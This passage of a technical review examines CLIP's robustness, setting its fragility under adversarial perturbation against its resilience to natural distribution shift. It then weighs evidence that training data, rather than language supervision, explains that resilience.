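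The query attacks give the largest gaps. NES left the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with 57.90% and CLIP's with 30.50%, a difference of 27.4 points. Sampling error is only about 3 points on each figure, so the gap is real. But CLIP started from a lower accuracy. The ImageNet-trained model kept about 76% of its ordinary accuracy. If CLIP had also kept 76% of its 59.85%, it would have scored about 45.5%. CLIP's lower starting point therefore accounts for about 12 points of the gap, and the other 15 remain to be explained. For ViT-B/16 the same calculation attributes about 15 of the 33 points to the starting point and leaves 17. (The ordinary accuracies come from ImageNet's full test set, not the 1,000 attacked images, so these figures are approximate.)

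The remaining gap shows that an attacker with limited information can fool CLIP with less effort. The ResNet-50 is vulnerable too, since BIM at the same budget reduced its accuracy from 76.13% to 0.10%. The perturbations exist for both models, but twelve rounds of NES find them more often for CLIP.

Wang and colleagues also report the median size of the smallest successful perturbation, which avoids the problem of scores at zero. With DeepFool, a white-box attack that moves towards the nearest boundary between classes, the median was 0.0020 of the full pixel range (half a brightness level) for the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and 0.0002 (a twentieth of a level) for CLIP's. This is the best evidence that CLIP is more fragile, but it too depends on ordinary accuracy if, as seems likely, images that a model already gets wrong count as needing no perturbation. About 40% of images would then count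 as zero for CLIP, and its median would be the perturbation that fools the easiest sixth of the images it gets right, compared with the easiest third for the ImageNet-trained model. If the distances were spread evenly from zero, the gap in accuracy alone would halve CLIP's median, which is well short of the tenfold difference.

The ViT comparison has another weakness. Wang and colleagues describe their standard models as trained on ImageNet, but 84.20% is unusually high for a ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs. Scores like this normally come from models pre-trained on the much larger ImageNet-21k. If that is the case here, the two ViT-B/16s differ in more than whether they learned from captions or labels, and some of the ImageNet-trained model's advantage could come from its extra data or training method.

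The transfer attacks mostly cancel CLIP's disadvantage and sometimes reverse it. Averaged over the four attacks, CLIP's ResNet-50 scored 52.9% and its ImageNet-trained counterpart 52.0%, although CLIP's ordinary accuracy was 16 points lower. CLIP kept about 88% of its ordinary accuracy and the ImageNet-trained model 68%. The ResNet-101s show the same pattern. The two versions of ViT-B/16 both kept about 94%, and the two versions of ViT-B/32 both kept about 97%. These results don't show that CLIP is robust, because the perturbations came from an ImageNet-trained ResNet-152 and tend to work best on models similar to the one that produced them. A ResNet-50 trained on the same photographs and labels is more similar to that model than CLIP's ResNet-50 is. Perturbations computed on a CLIP model might well produce the opposite result.

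Even under query attacks, neither CLIP nor the standard models were consistently more robust on CIFAR-10. The standard models had a new linear classifier on top, and CLIP ran zero-shot. Wang and colleagues write that CLIP was more vulnerable to transfer and query attacks, but under NES, a query attack, CLIP's ResNet-50 kept 17.70% accuracy and the ImageNet-trained one kept 1.10%. For ResNet-101, the scores were 33.90% and 3.00%. The ViT-B/16 results went the other way, with 62.80% for CLIP's and 83.90% for the standard model. The standard ViT-B/16's reported 91.10% accuracy under BIM, a white-box attack, looks like the result of a failed attack, since DeepFool reduced its accuracy to zero. Robust accuracy depends on the strongest attack, so only the DeepFool result counts.

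On ImageNet photographs, CLIP seems easier to fool than an ImageNet-trained model, particularly for an attacker who can only query the model. The difference is smaller than it looks from the raw scores, and the CIFAR-10 results show that it can reverse depending on the dataset and the encoder's design.

### Attacking the sketches themselves

RoZ tests sketches and perturbed photographs separately. *Robust CLIP* applied the attack to the shifted images, so the same pictures served for both tests. The attack uses two methods from AutoAttack and is much stronger than most of those in RoZ. The undefended 2021 ViT-L/14 version of CLIP correctly labelled 87.9% of ImageNet-R's images and 59.6% of ImageNet-Sketch's. When the attack could change each pixel value by up to 2/255, or two brightness levels, accuracy fell to 0.0% on ImageNet-R and 0.1% on ImageNet-Sketch, and at 4/255 it was 0.0% on both.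 Even the smaller change completely removed CLIP's large advantage over ImageNet-trained models on both sets.

The result doesn't depend on the subject of the images either. In 2025, Su and Balogh tested the undefended ViT-B/32 on thirteen datasets, including pets, flowers, cars, aircraft, food, textures and satellite photographs. Its average accuracy was 62.57% on the original images and 0.11% under ten steps of projected gradient descent at 4/255. Accuracy under attack was zero on seven of the datasets, including Food101, where CLIP labels 83.88% of the original images correctly, and Country211, where it names the right country for only 15.25%. The highest accuracy under attack was 0.59%, on a collection of everyday objects.

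### Where CLIP's resilience to natural changes runs out

CLIP's advantage on unfamiliar images varies with what is unfamiliar about them. Tu, Deng and Gedeon's 2023 study, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)*, compared 83 CLIP models (51 zero-shot and 32 with extra training on ImageNet) with 127 ImageNet classifiers. It used ImageNet-X, a version of ImageNet's test set labelled with what is unusual about each photograph, such as the object's colour, size or pose. For each of ten such factors, the researchers compared a model's accuracy on photographs with that factor to the accuracy predicted from its overall accuracy. This applies the idea of effective robustness to one factor at a time.

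CLIP models did better than the other models on colour, shape, texture, unusual subcategories of a class, and objects that appear larger or smaller than usual. They did worse when the object had an unusual pose or was only partly visible, and about the same when the background was unusual. The pose result need not conflict with CLIP's positive effective robustness on ObjectNet, because ObjectNet changes the background and the camera's viewpoint as well as rotating objects.

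Tu and colleagues also measured whether models rely on shape or texture, using images in which the two conflict, such as an object with the surface of something else. CLIP models, both ResNet-like and transformers, more often chose the class that matched the shape. This fits CLIP's high scores on line drawings but seems at odds with its low scores on Stylized ImageNet, where shape is also the useful clue. Both results can hold because shape bias measures only how often a model chooses shape over texture when it picks one of them, so a model can nearly always prefer shape and still recognise few of the repainted objects.

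Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024) extended their earlier study in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, testing 84 zero-shot CLIP models and adding corruptions that account for a scene's three-dimensional layout. For example, blur from a camera focused too close affects distant objects more than near ones. CLIP models with convolutional encoders were more stable under these corruptions than those with Vision Transformers.

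The ranking reverses for ordinary corruptions. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang et al., 2026) tested four CLIP encoders from 2021 and two versions of DINOv2, which Meta trained on 142 million images without captions. The tests used nine common image edits, including JPEG compression, changes in brightness and contrast, fog and Gaussian noise. Transformers were more stable than ResNets of similar size under all nine. Together, the two studies suggest that a ranking of architectures holds only for the kind of corruption used to produce it.

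Liu and colleagues measured stability without using class labels. They edited each image in several ways at different strengths, computed the embeddings of the edited versions and measured the radius of the smallest ball containing them all. The radius is 0 if the edits leave the embedding unchanged and 1 if they scatter it evenly in all directions. By this measure, they judged both the CLIP and the DINOv2 encoders generally non-robust. Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. Glass blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, reduced a zero-shot classifier's ImageNet accuracy by 9.4%. Wang and colleagues found that ImageNet-C's version of the same blur reduced the accuracy of CLIP's ViT-B/16 from 68.43% to 33.22%, so the damage probably depends a good deal on the strength of the blur. Common corruptions reduce CLIP's accuracy gradually as they get stronger, whereas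 an adversarial perturbation that few people would notice reduces it to zero.

### Confidence under shift and under attack

The two kinds of test also differ in whether CLIP's confidence helps predict its mistakes. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. Tu and colleagues found that CLIP models are not always better calibrated than other ImageNet models, contrary to earlier reports. But CLIP's confidence stayed reasonably reliable under natural shift after they adjusted the temperature on ordinary ImageNet images.

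Adversarial attacks can make CLIP more confident, even though harder images usually make it less so. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, measured CLIP's uncertainty on CIFAR-10 images before and after attacks with a perturbation budget of 1/255. CLIP was often less uncertain about the attacked images than about the originals, and the same trend appeared on several other datasets.

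Their method treats each class description as a source of evidence. The evidence for class k is

αₖ = exp((cos(f, tₖ) + 1) / τ′), with τ′ = 0.07

where f is the image embedding and tₖ the embedding of the description. One part of the uncertainty, which reflects a lack of evidence, is then C / (α₀ + C), where C is the number of classes and α₀ is the total evidence for all of them. Raising an image's similarity to one wrong description by 0.07 multiplies the evidence for that class by e, or about 2.7. If the similarities to the other descriptions stay about the same, the total rises and the uncertainty falls. A successful attack can therefore make CLIP both wrong and sure of itself, as in Fort's examples, where the wrong class reached a probability above 90%. A developer who planned to reject low-confidence answers could catch some of CLIP's mistakes on odd photographs this way, but would miss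 many attacks.

### Newer encoders

The evidence on encoders newer than CLIP is thinner. Tu and colleagues tested SigLIP, a 2023 variant from Google that learns to judge each image-caption pair separately instead of picking the right caption from a batch. They found it more robust than ordinary CLIP in some respects but poorly calibrated, and concluded that no way of training these models was best at everything. In 2025, Google released SigLIP 2 and Meta released DINOv3. Neither the study that included SigLIP nor the one that included DINOv2 covers these successors, and neither compares accuracy on sketches with accuracy under an optimised attack. It is therefore unclear from them whether SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 show the same split as CLIP.

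The RoZ results give some reason to expect that they do. Under BIM, the undefended ResNets and ViTs all fell to about 2% or less on ImageNet, whether they had learned from labels or captions and whether they did well or badly on sketches. SigLIP 2 would be simple to check because it has a text encoder and can be tested zero-shot in the same way as CLIP. DINOv3 is harder to compare because, like DINOv2, it learns from images alone. A tester would usually have to train a classifier on top of it, and its score under attack would depend partly on that classifier.

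## Training data as the source of robustness to natural shift

An ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 and CLIP's ResNet-50 have similar image encoders, but nearly everything about their training differs, and any of these differences could explain why CLIP does better on sketches and artwork. Fang and colleagues examined the differences one by one and concluded that the training distribution, the mix of images a model learns from, accounts for almost all of CLIP's effective robustness. They did not test altered images, so their conclusion doesn't extend to adversarial perturbation.

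### Ruling out four of five causes

Radford and colleagues had found that CLIP's architecture and size made no difference to its effective robustness. Fang and colleagues considered five other possible causes: the size of the training set, the training distribution, language supervision during training, the prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

They ruled out dataset size because Miller and colleagues had found that models trained on a fraction of a dataset stay on the same line as models trained on all of it. If that holds for CLIP too, the size of its 400-million-image training set raised its accuracy but can't have lifted it above the line.

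To test language supervision, Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and labels, and no existing dataset was suitable. ImageNet's 2012 training set does not include the sources of its images, but a larger release from autumn 2011 lists a web address for each of its 14,197,122 images. The team kept the Flickr addresses for the 1,000 standard classes, which left 642,147 images, and retrieved the original text from Flickr. They then removed images that were not in the 2012 training set and any text with profanity. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-Captions, has 463,622 images, each with its ImageNet label and its Flickr title, description and tags. The class name appears somewhere in the text for 94% of the images, but the rest of the text is often uninformative. For example, an image of a rocking chair is titled "SILENT ROCKER".

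They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder on the captions, and the same encoder with a linear classifier on the labels. The CLIP model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the classifier 48.7%. Comparing these two models directly would mostly measure that gap in accuracy, so they also trained on subsets of the images to get models with a range of accuracies. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

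| Training on ImageNet-Captions | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, 30% of the images | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Captions, all images | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 |
| Captions, with CLIP's text encoder frozen | 38.3 | 30.2 | 15.5 | 5.0 | 11.6 |
| Labels, all images | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 |
| Labels written as "A photo of a ..." | 50.5 | 39.6 | 17.4 | 7.5 | 13.9 |

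The models in the first two rows have similar ImageNet accuracy. Their scores are within a point of each other on three of the four shifted sets, and the caption-trained model leads by about 3 points on ObjectNet. Fang and colleagues concluded that both kinds of model follow roughly the same line. Neither model comes close to OpenAI's ResNet-50, which scores about 60% on ImageNet-R. The sketch results are weak evidence, however, because both models recognise only 3% of sketches, which leaves little room for a difference.

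Half a million captions might be too few for a text encoder to learn much, so the team took the text encoder from OpenAI's CLIP, which had learned from 400 million captions, and paired it with an untrained image encoder. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6% when the text encoder kept training and to 38.3% when they froze its weights. Accuracy on the shifted datasets rose by about as much as the line predicts. At 38.3% ImageNet accuracy, interpolating between label-trained models gives about 15% on ImageNet-R, 6% on ImageNet-Sketch and 10% on ObjectNet. The frozen version scored 15.5%, 5.0% and 11.6%.

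Another variant replaced each caption with a template containing the label. This model was more accurate than the ordinary classifier on ImageNet, so the low accuracy with real captions comes largely from the captions, not the contrastive method. But the model was less accurate than the classifier on all four shifted sets.

Fang and colleagues then tried more than a hundred ways of writing the prompts for a trained CLIP model. They varied the templates (OpenAI's, none, or random words), the source of the class names, the number of templates from 1 to 80, and the number of synonyms per class. Some variants had higher effective robustness, but only because they were less accurate. A model can gain effective robustness by guessing. For an invented example, suppose that the baseline is logit(β(x)) = logit(x) − 1. A model on this line with 80% ordinary accuracy scores 59.5% on shifted images.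 If it guesses at random among 1,000 classes on half of all images, its accuracies halve to about 40% and 30%. But the baseline predicts only about 20% for a model with 40% ordinary accuracy, so guessing raised its effective robustness from 0 to 10 points. The team found that the gains from prompts were no larger than the gains from mixing in a random classifier.

The last candidate was the contrastive loss, which other methods use without any text. SimCLR, for example, treats two distorted copies of the same image as the matching pair. SimCLRv2 and two related methods, SimSiam and SwAV, showed little or no effective robustness after learning from ImageNet. The masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden parts of an image and has no contrastive loss, did somewhat better. Its effective robustness is still far below CLIP's, and Fang and colleagues describe the source of that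 robustness as an open question. MAE is a small exception to the claim that only the training distribution matters.

### Removing the text encoder

These experiments left the training distribution as the most likely explanation, but ImageNet-Captions contains only ImageNet photographs, and captions might help only when the images are more varied. The slides for the team's conference talk, *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in CLIP*, show the design as a grid of two image sources, each with and without language. The missing combination was varied web images without language supervision.

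They used YFCC-15M, a set of 14,829,396 captioned Flickr images that had also been part of CLIP's training data. They started from a ViT-B/16 trained with SimCLR on the images alone. To label the images, they searched each caption for the names of ImageNet's classes and their synonyms, and discarded every image whose caption matched no class or more than one. They then trained the model as an ordinary classifier for one pass through the remaining 1,694,125 images, or 11.4% of the set.

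The classifier reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model with the same image encoder, trained on all the images and captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%. Both models kept about 53% of their ImageNet accuracy under shift, and Fang and colleagues found that they had similar effective robustness.

The labels in this procedure still come from captions, but the method has no text encoder and learns nothing from the wording beyond a class name. The labels are also uneven. The most common class had 280,351 images, the rarest had one, and 47 classes, including the French horn and the tiger shark, had none. Sampling the classes equally raised ImageNet accuracy from 15.0% to 32.1% in otherwise identical runs. CLIP seems to need less rebalancing. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) reports that it handles imbalanced data better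 than supervised models do, and that more descriptive captions increase this advantage.

Fang and colleagues think captions contribute to CLIP's robustness indirectly. Captions let researchers train on hundreds of millions of varied images without paying anyone to label them, and Fang and colleagues attribute the robustness to that variety.

### Web sources differ

Fang and colleagues had used only two datasets, one with fewer than a million images. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 encoder on six web sources of 5 to 15.5 million image-text pairs each. The sources were YFCC, Wikipedia, Reddit (the RedCaps dataset), the stock-image site Shutterstock, the web-page collection Conceptual Captions, and a 15-million-image part of LAION, which comes from a general web crawl.

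No source was best on every shift. Models trained on Shutterstock did best on ImageNet-Sketch, and those trained on RedCaps had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. Shutterstock, LAION and Conceptual Captions were well ahead of the others on ImageNet-R. On ImageNet-V2, models from all six sources followed the same line. Some of these results fit what the sources contain. Shutterstock sells many drawn illustrations, and RedCaps comes from selected Reddit forums that contain mostly photographs, which is also what ObjectNet contains.

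Nguyen and colleagues trained CLIP on 7.5 million pairs from YFCC and 7.5 million from LAION, and the model's line fell between those of models trained on each source alone. Changing the proportions moved the line smoothly from one to the other. The line stayed in the middle when they used all 30 million pairs, which supports the claim that dataset size isn't the cause. A model trained on all six sources in equal parts was less robust on each shift than a model trained on the best single source for that shift.

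They found the same pattern when they trained a separate model on each source and averaged the models' outputs. The averaged model lay on the line for a single model trained on the mixture. A developer can therefore estimate how adding a new source will affect robustness without training on the combined data.

### Why mixing dilutes robustness

Nguyen and colleagues derive this result for a simple two-class problem. Each training image is a vector x = yθ + noise, where y is +1 or −1 for the two classes and θ is the direction that separates them in that source. A basic learner estimates θ by averaging yᵢxᵢ over n training images, and classifies new images with this estimate. Each test set j has its own direction θⱼ. With many images and many dimensions d, the accuracy on test set j approaches

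Accⱼ = Φ( cos(θⱼ, θ) · ρⱼ · ρ√(n/d) / ξ )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, ρ and ρⱼ measure how strong the signal is compared with the noise in the training and test images, and ξ measures the randomness of the training method. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the accuracies on an ordinary set (1) and a shifted set (2) and dividing gives

Φ⁻¹(Acc₂) / Φ⁻¹(Acc₁) = cos(θ₂, θ) ρ₂ / (cos(θ₁, θ) ρ₁)

The number of images and the training method cancel out, so all models trained on one source lie on one line. The slope of that line depends on the source only through the direction θ. This is a simplified version of the regularity that Miller and colleagues found in real models, with Φ⁻¹ in place of the logit.

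A learner trained on equal numbers of images from two sources, A and B, ends up with the average of their two directions. If θ₁ and θ₂ have the same length and the test sets are equally noisy, the slope is (θ₂ · θ) / (θ₁ · θ). For example, source A has slope 0.2 if these two products are 0.2 and 1.0, and source B has slope 0.75 if they are 0.6 and 0.8. The mixture then has slope (0.2 + 0.6) / (1.0 + 0.8), or about 0.44. A model with 84% ordinary accuracy would score about 58% on the shifted set if it had learned from A, 77% from B and 67% from the mixture, where guessing gives 50%.

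This linear classifier can learn only one direction, so it can't use one cue for photographs and another for drawings. The theorem doesn't rule out that a deep network could. The evidence that real networks also dilute robustness comes from the experiments, which cover one image encoder and at most 30 million pairs.

According to a related theorem by Nguyen and colleagues, if a more robust model scores the training examples and higher-scoring examples are more likely to be kept, a model trained on the filtered dataset should be more robust than one trained on everything. LAION's makers filtered web images in a similar way, using one of OpenAI's CLIP models to measure how well each image matched its text and removing every pair with a similarity below 0.3. Nguyen and colleagues offer their theorem as a possible explanation of why this works, not a full justification.

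### From small models to CLIP

Most of these models are much weaker than OpenAI's. Results from a model that gets 31.5% on ImageNet apply to CLIP only if the lines continue unchanged to higher accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues give reasons to think they do. OpenAI's CLIP models of different sizes fall on a common trend, and small models from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, share that trend even when trained on 15 million pairs or fewer.

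Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, argued that projecting from low to high accuracy is unsafe because the straight-line relationship no longer holds for all shifts and all newer architectures. They instead made the task easier by using only 100 ImageNet classes, so that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch can exceed 90% accuracy. Their dataset, JANuS, draws images from four sources (ImageNet, OpenImages, LAION and YFCC), and every image has both a caption and a class label.

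"Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget" measures robustness as average accuracy on four shifted sets: ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-A. A ResNet-50 trained with labels on 2.4 million images reached 70% on this measure and 93% ordinary accuracy. The paper judges both figures comparable to those of OpenAI's ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million images. Caption training gave no robustness advantage at any size tested, and at larger sizes it did worse than training on labels.

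Feuer and colleagues also report that more data reliably improves robustness, which seems to contradict Fang and colleagues. Average accuracy under shift rose from 42% with about 120,000 images to 51% with twice as many, 66% with ten times as many and 70% with twenty times as many. But this accuracy isn't effective robustness, and the larger training sets also added new sources, so size and distribution changed together.

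Two ResNet-50s help separate the effect of the training distribution from the effect of training set size. Both were trained on about 1.2 million images and tested on the same 100 classes. The one trained on standard ImageNet scored 95.6% on ordinary images and 50.5% under shift, while the one trained on JANuS scored 90.8% and 65.5%. A model pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, a set ten times larger, reached only 53.8% under shift. The JANuS model had the advantage of learning only the 100 tested classes, but that should also have helped it on ordinary images, where it did worse. These results fit the claim that the training distribution matters more than the size of the training set.

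Architecture matters more in Feuer and colleagues' results than in Fang and colleagues' account. Among models trained only on ImageNet's 1.2 million images, VGG-16, a design from 2014, scored 25% on sketches, while VOLO-D5, a newer transformer-based design, scored 55%. Feuer and colleagues report that such gains are out of proportion to the gains in ordinary accuracy, so the training distribution isn't the only thing that can produce effective robustness. This doesn't undermine the training-data explanation of CLIP's robustness, because the comparison of OpenAI's ResNet-50 with an ImageNet-trained one already holds the basic design fixed.

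Feuer and colleagues found hints that learning from captions might be an advantage for training sets above 400 million images. They couldn't test this properly because nobody had publicly released a Vision Transformer trained with ordinary labels on that much data. CLIP's training set is at the edge of this range.

A more recent comparison has the same limit. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, trained CLIP and DINO, a method that learns from images alone, on the same 10 million web images with the same ViT-B/16 encoder, then trained a linear classifier on each encoder's output. CLIP scored 65.8% on ImageNet and 53.0% on ImageNet-V2, and DINO scored 66.4% and 53.5%. The authors take this as agreement with Fang and colleagues. But both models lose about 13 points on ImageNet-V2, close to the 12 points that Fang and colleagues give for typical ImageNet models,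 while OpenAI's CLIP loses about 6. The experiment therefore compares two models that show little effective robustness, possibly because the final classifier learned from ImageNet. It also did not test the models on sketches or artwork, where CLIP's advantage is largest.

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some evidence against training data as the source of robustness. Adding language guidance to small supervised models improved their results under shift from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, to sets such as ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. The guidance also raised accuracy on TinyImageNet itself, so some improvement under shift would be expected anyway.

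### From YFCC to OpenAI's private data

OpenAI hasn't released CLIP's training images, so all these experiments use substitutes, which vary a great deal. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compares ImageNet-trained models with CLIP models trained on about 15 million pairs from YFCC or LAION. On ImageNet-R, average effective robustness was about 6 points higher for the YFCC models than for the ImageNet models, and about 19 points higher for the LAION models. Training on YFCC therefore explains a modest effect, and the claim that training data explains all of CLIP's much larger advantage depends on results from sources like LAION.

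LAION isn't fully independent evidence, because its images were selected partly using CLIP. If filtering passes on some of the filtering model's robustness, as Nguyen and colleagues' theorem suggests, models trained on LAION may get part of their robustness from the data OpenAI used to train CLIP. The same applies to the LAION images in JANuS.

Shi and colleagues also raise a more basic problem: effective robustness uses ImageNet accuracy as the baseline for every model, but ImageNet differs somewhat from the data a YFCC-trained model has seen. When they used accuracy on held-out YFCC images as the baseline instead, the ranking on ImageNet-V2 reversed and the ImageNet-trained models looked more robust. A model's effective robustness looks higher when the baseline test set doesn't match its training data.

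Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from two ordinary accuracies, one for each training source:

logit(β(x, y)) = a · logit(x) + c · logit(y) + b

where x is the model's accuracy on ImageNet and y its accuracy on held-out images from YFCC or LAION, with labels that the team generated by matching captions to class names. For models trained on ImageNet, LAION or a mixture, this raised the share of variation explained on ImageNet-R from 22% to 98%. The average effective robustness of the YFCC models fell from 2.59 points to 0.77, and that of the LAION models from 5.96 to zero.

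This is compatible with Fang and colleagues' main claim, since a model's accuracy on each source depends on its training data. But it challenges the idea that web-trained models have a general ability to handle unfamiliar pictures. Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models have no more effective robustness than ordinary classifiers after controlling for both accuracies. That conclusion may be too strong, because if the held-out LAION images include drawings and artwork, as web images often do, controlling for accuracy on them removes part of the advantage that needs explaining. The method also requires knowing the training distribution, so nobody outside OpenAI can apply it directly to the original CLIP.

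### What "diverse" means

Fang and colleagues attribute CLIP's robustness to a "more diverse" training distribution, but they didn't measure diversity, and in their experiments the term covers any difference between ImageNet and the data from YFCC and CLIP. Drawing on more websites can't explain the robustness, because Nguyen and colleagues' six-source mixture drew on the most and was never the most robust. In their theory, a source's usefulness depends on how well its images separate the classes in the shifted test compared with the ordinary one. A source can therefore be good for sketches but poor for unusual viewpoints.

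Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, measure variety by the number of visual styles in the training data, with the total number of images kept about the same. They started with natural photographs and added clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches in different combinations. They tested CLIP on sketches of classes that it had never seen in sketch form. Accuracy was 19.5% with photographs alone and 30.1% with every added style except sketches. Adding sketches of the tested classes raised it to 44.3%, so variety alone closed a little under half of the gap between 19.5% and 44.3%. The resemblance between CLIP's training images and the test images should therefore be considered separately from variety. Supervised classifiers also became more robust as the number of styles grew, though CLIP stayed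 ahead of them.

Some training styles helped a lot, others did nothing or slightly lowered accuracy, and no combination of other styles worked for the doodles. When the training set included sketches of only some of the candidate classes, accuracy on the remaining classes was slightly lower than with no sketches. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to link the sketch style with the classes sketched in the training set. Accuracy improved by about 8 points when they used sketches of classes that were not among the possible answers.

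"Diverse data" thus means a variety of visual styles that share enough with the test images, spread across classes so that style doesn't predict the class. This definition leaves open which styles are needed, in what proportions, and with how many examples of each. These details are unknown for CLIP because OpenAI has described how it searched for the images, but not what kinds of images it found.

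## Whether CLIP generalises to sketches or has already seen them

ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch count as tests of natural distribution shift because ImageNet consists almost entirely of photographs. The magpie sketch is a new kind of picture for a classifier trained on ImageNet, but CLIP learned from 400 million web images, which probably included many drawings and perhaps some of magpies. On the skeptical view, CLIP's advantage on these sets comes from this familiarity, so a high score on them would be no evidence that CLIP can handle a kind of image it has never seen.

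CLIP may have seen the test images, or pictures very close to them, during training. It may instead have seen many kinds of drawings, none especially close to the test images. An experiment can rule out close matches without ruling out general familiarity with drawings, and much of the disagreement below comes from this distinction.

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so researchers have studied this question using LAION-400M, a public set of about 400 million captioned web images, and CLIP models trained on it.

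### Copies and close matches in web data

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) searched for training images that closely match test images. They passed both sets through a CLIP image encoder and used the cosine similarity of two embeddings to measure how alike two images are in content and style. They counted a test image as having a near duplicate if some training image lay within a distance of 0.05.

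By this measure, 1,553 of the 50,889 images in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) have near duplicates in LAION-400M, but only 18 (0.04%) have them in ImageNet's training set. ImageNet's own test photographs have more near duplicates in ImageNet's training set (2.67%) than in LAION-400M (0.14%). ObjectNet, which contains photographs with unusual viewpoints and backgrounds, has none in either by the same measure.

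Near duplicates alone can't explain CLIP's lead on sketches, since they affect only 3.1% of the sketches and so can add at most 3.1 points of accuracy. But 97.94% of the sketches are more similar to some image in LAION-400M's training set than to any in ImageNet's. The figure is 87.88% for ImageNet-R and 16.80% for ImageNet's test photographs.

Similarity to the training images also predicts accuracy. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly labelled about 35% of sketches whose nearest training image had a similarity of only 0.38, and up to 69% when that image was almost identical. This fits the claim that CLIP does well on sketches because it has seen similar ones, but there could be another cause. A clear, conventional drawing of a magpie is easy to recognise and is also the kind of drawing people post online, so CLIP may label it correctly even if similar drawings in the training data didn't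 help.

The overlap analysis in RoZ, a benchmark from Wang and colleagues, has the same difficulty. They used CLIP's ResNet50x16 image encoder to find test images that closely resembled pictures in YFCC100M, the Flickr collection from which part of CLIP's training data came. When they removed those test images, accuracy fell on ImageNet-V2 and rose on Stylized ImageNet, which contains photographs repainted by a computer. Wang and colleagues concluded that overlap accounts for CLIP's robustness to natural shift "at least in part". They also searched Google Images with pictures from ImageNet-V2 and found very similar or identical ones.

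The evidence is weak for two reasons. Deleting test images changes the test, and the deleted images may have been easier. ImageNet-V2 is also poorly suited to finding the source of CLIP's robustness, because its photographs come from Flickr, as YFCC100M's do, and CLIP's advantage is smallest on it. A better experiment would keep the test fixed and change the training data.

### Removing the closest training images

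In a rough first test, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) removed 50, 100 or 150 million images from LAION-200M, a deduplicated copy of LAION-400M, and trained a new CLIP model on each remainder. When they removed the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch first, accuracy on sketches fell much faster than when they removed images at random. When they removed the least similar images first, they could discard about half the data with almost no loss of accuracy.

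So the images that resemble the test matter most. But removing 50 million images or more takes away photographs of ImageNet's objects as well as drawings of them, and accuracy fell on the other ImageNet-based sets too. The team needed a way of removing only what gives LAION its advantage over ImageNet. Their main experiment has four steps:

1. For each test image, find the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set and record its similarity.
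2. Remove from LAION-200M every image that is more similar to that test image than the recorded value.
3. Add ImageNet's training images to what is left, with captions such as "a photo of a magpie". Every test image now has a nearest neighbour exactly as similar as the one it has in ImageNet.
4. Train a CLIP model from scratch on the result, and compare it with a model trained on LAION-200M and ImageNet with nothing removed.

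In symbols, the team removed a training image x if, for any test image t,

s(t, x) > max over y in ImageNet of s(t, y)

where s is the cosine similarity of the embeddings. Suppose that the closest ImageNet picture to the magpie sketch has a similarity of 0.60. A web drawing of a magpie at 0.75 has to go, while a drawing of a crow at 0.55 can stay unless it is too close to some other test image.

The team repeated this for each of six test sets. They removed 8.3 million images, about 4% of the total, to match ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million to match ImageNet-R. For each of the other four sets, they removed fewer than 400,000. The table gives percent accuracy for CLIP's ViT-B/32 design after some of these removals, with an ImageNet-trained ResNet-101 for comparison.

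| Training images | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M and ImageNet | 68.66 | 50.21 | 72.90 | 23.33 | 43.99 |
| Without images closest to ImageNet-Sketch | 68.34 | 44.78 | 69.35 | 22.70 | 44.12 |
| Without images closest to ImageNet-R | 68.71 | 46.92 | 69.48 | 23.44 | 45.08 |
| Without images closest to ObjectNet | 68.75 | 50.14 | 72.82 | 22.70 | 43.73 |
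| Without images closest to any of the six sets | 68.05 | 44.12 | 67.88 | 22.15 | 44.39 |
| ImageNet only (ResNet-101) | 77.21 | 27.58 | 39.81 | 4.47 | 36.63 |

Removing the training images closest to the test images lowered the model's accuracy by 5.4 points on sketches and 3.4 on ImageNet-R. An ImageNet-trained model with 68.34% ordinary accuracy would score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, according to the baseline for effective robustness. The model trained without the closest images scored 44.78%, about 30 points more. Close matches therefore account for roughly 15% of the lead over ImageNet-trained models on sketches, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that high similarity between training and test images is insufficient to explain CLIP's performance. They suggested that CLIP uses the scale and diversity of its data to learn features that generalise better.

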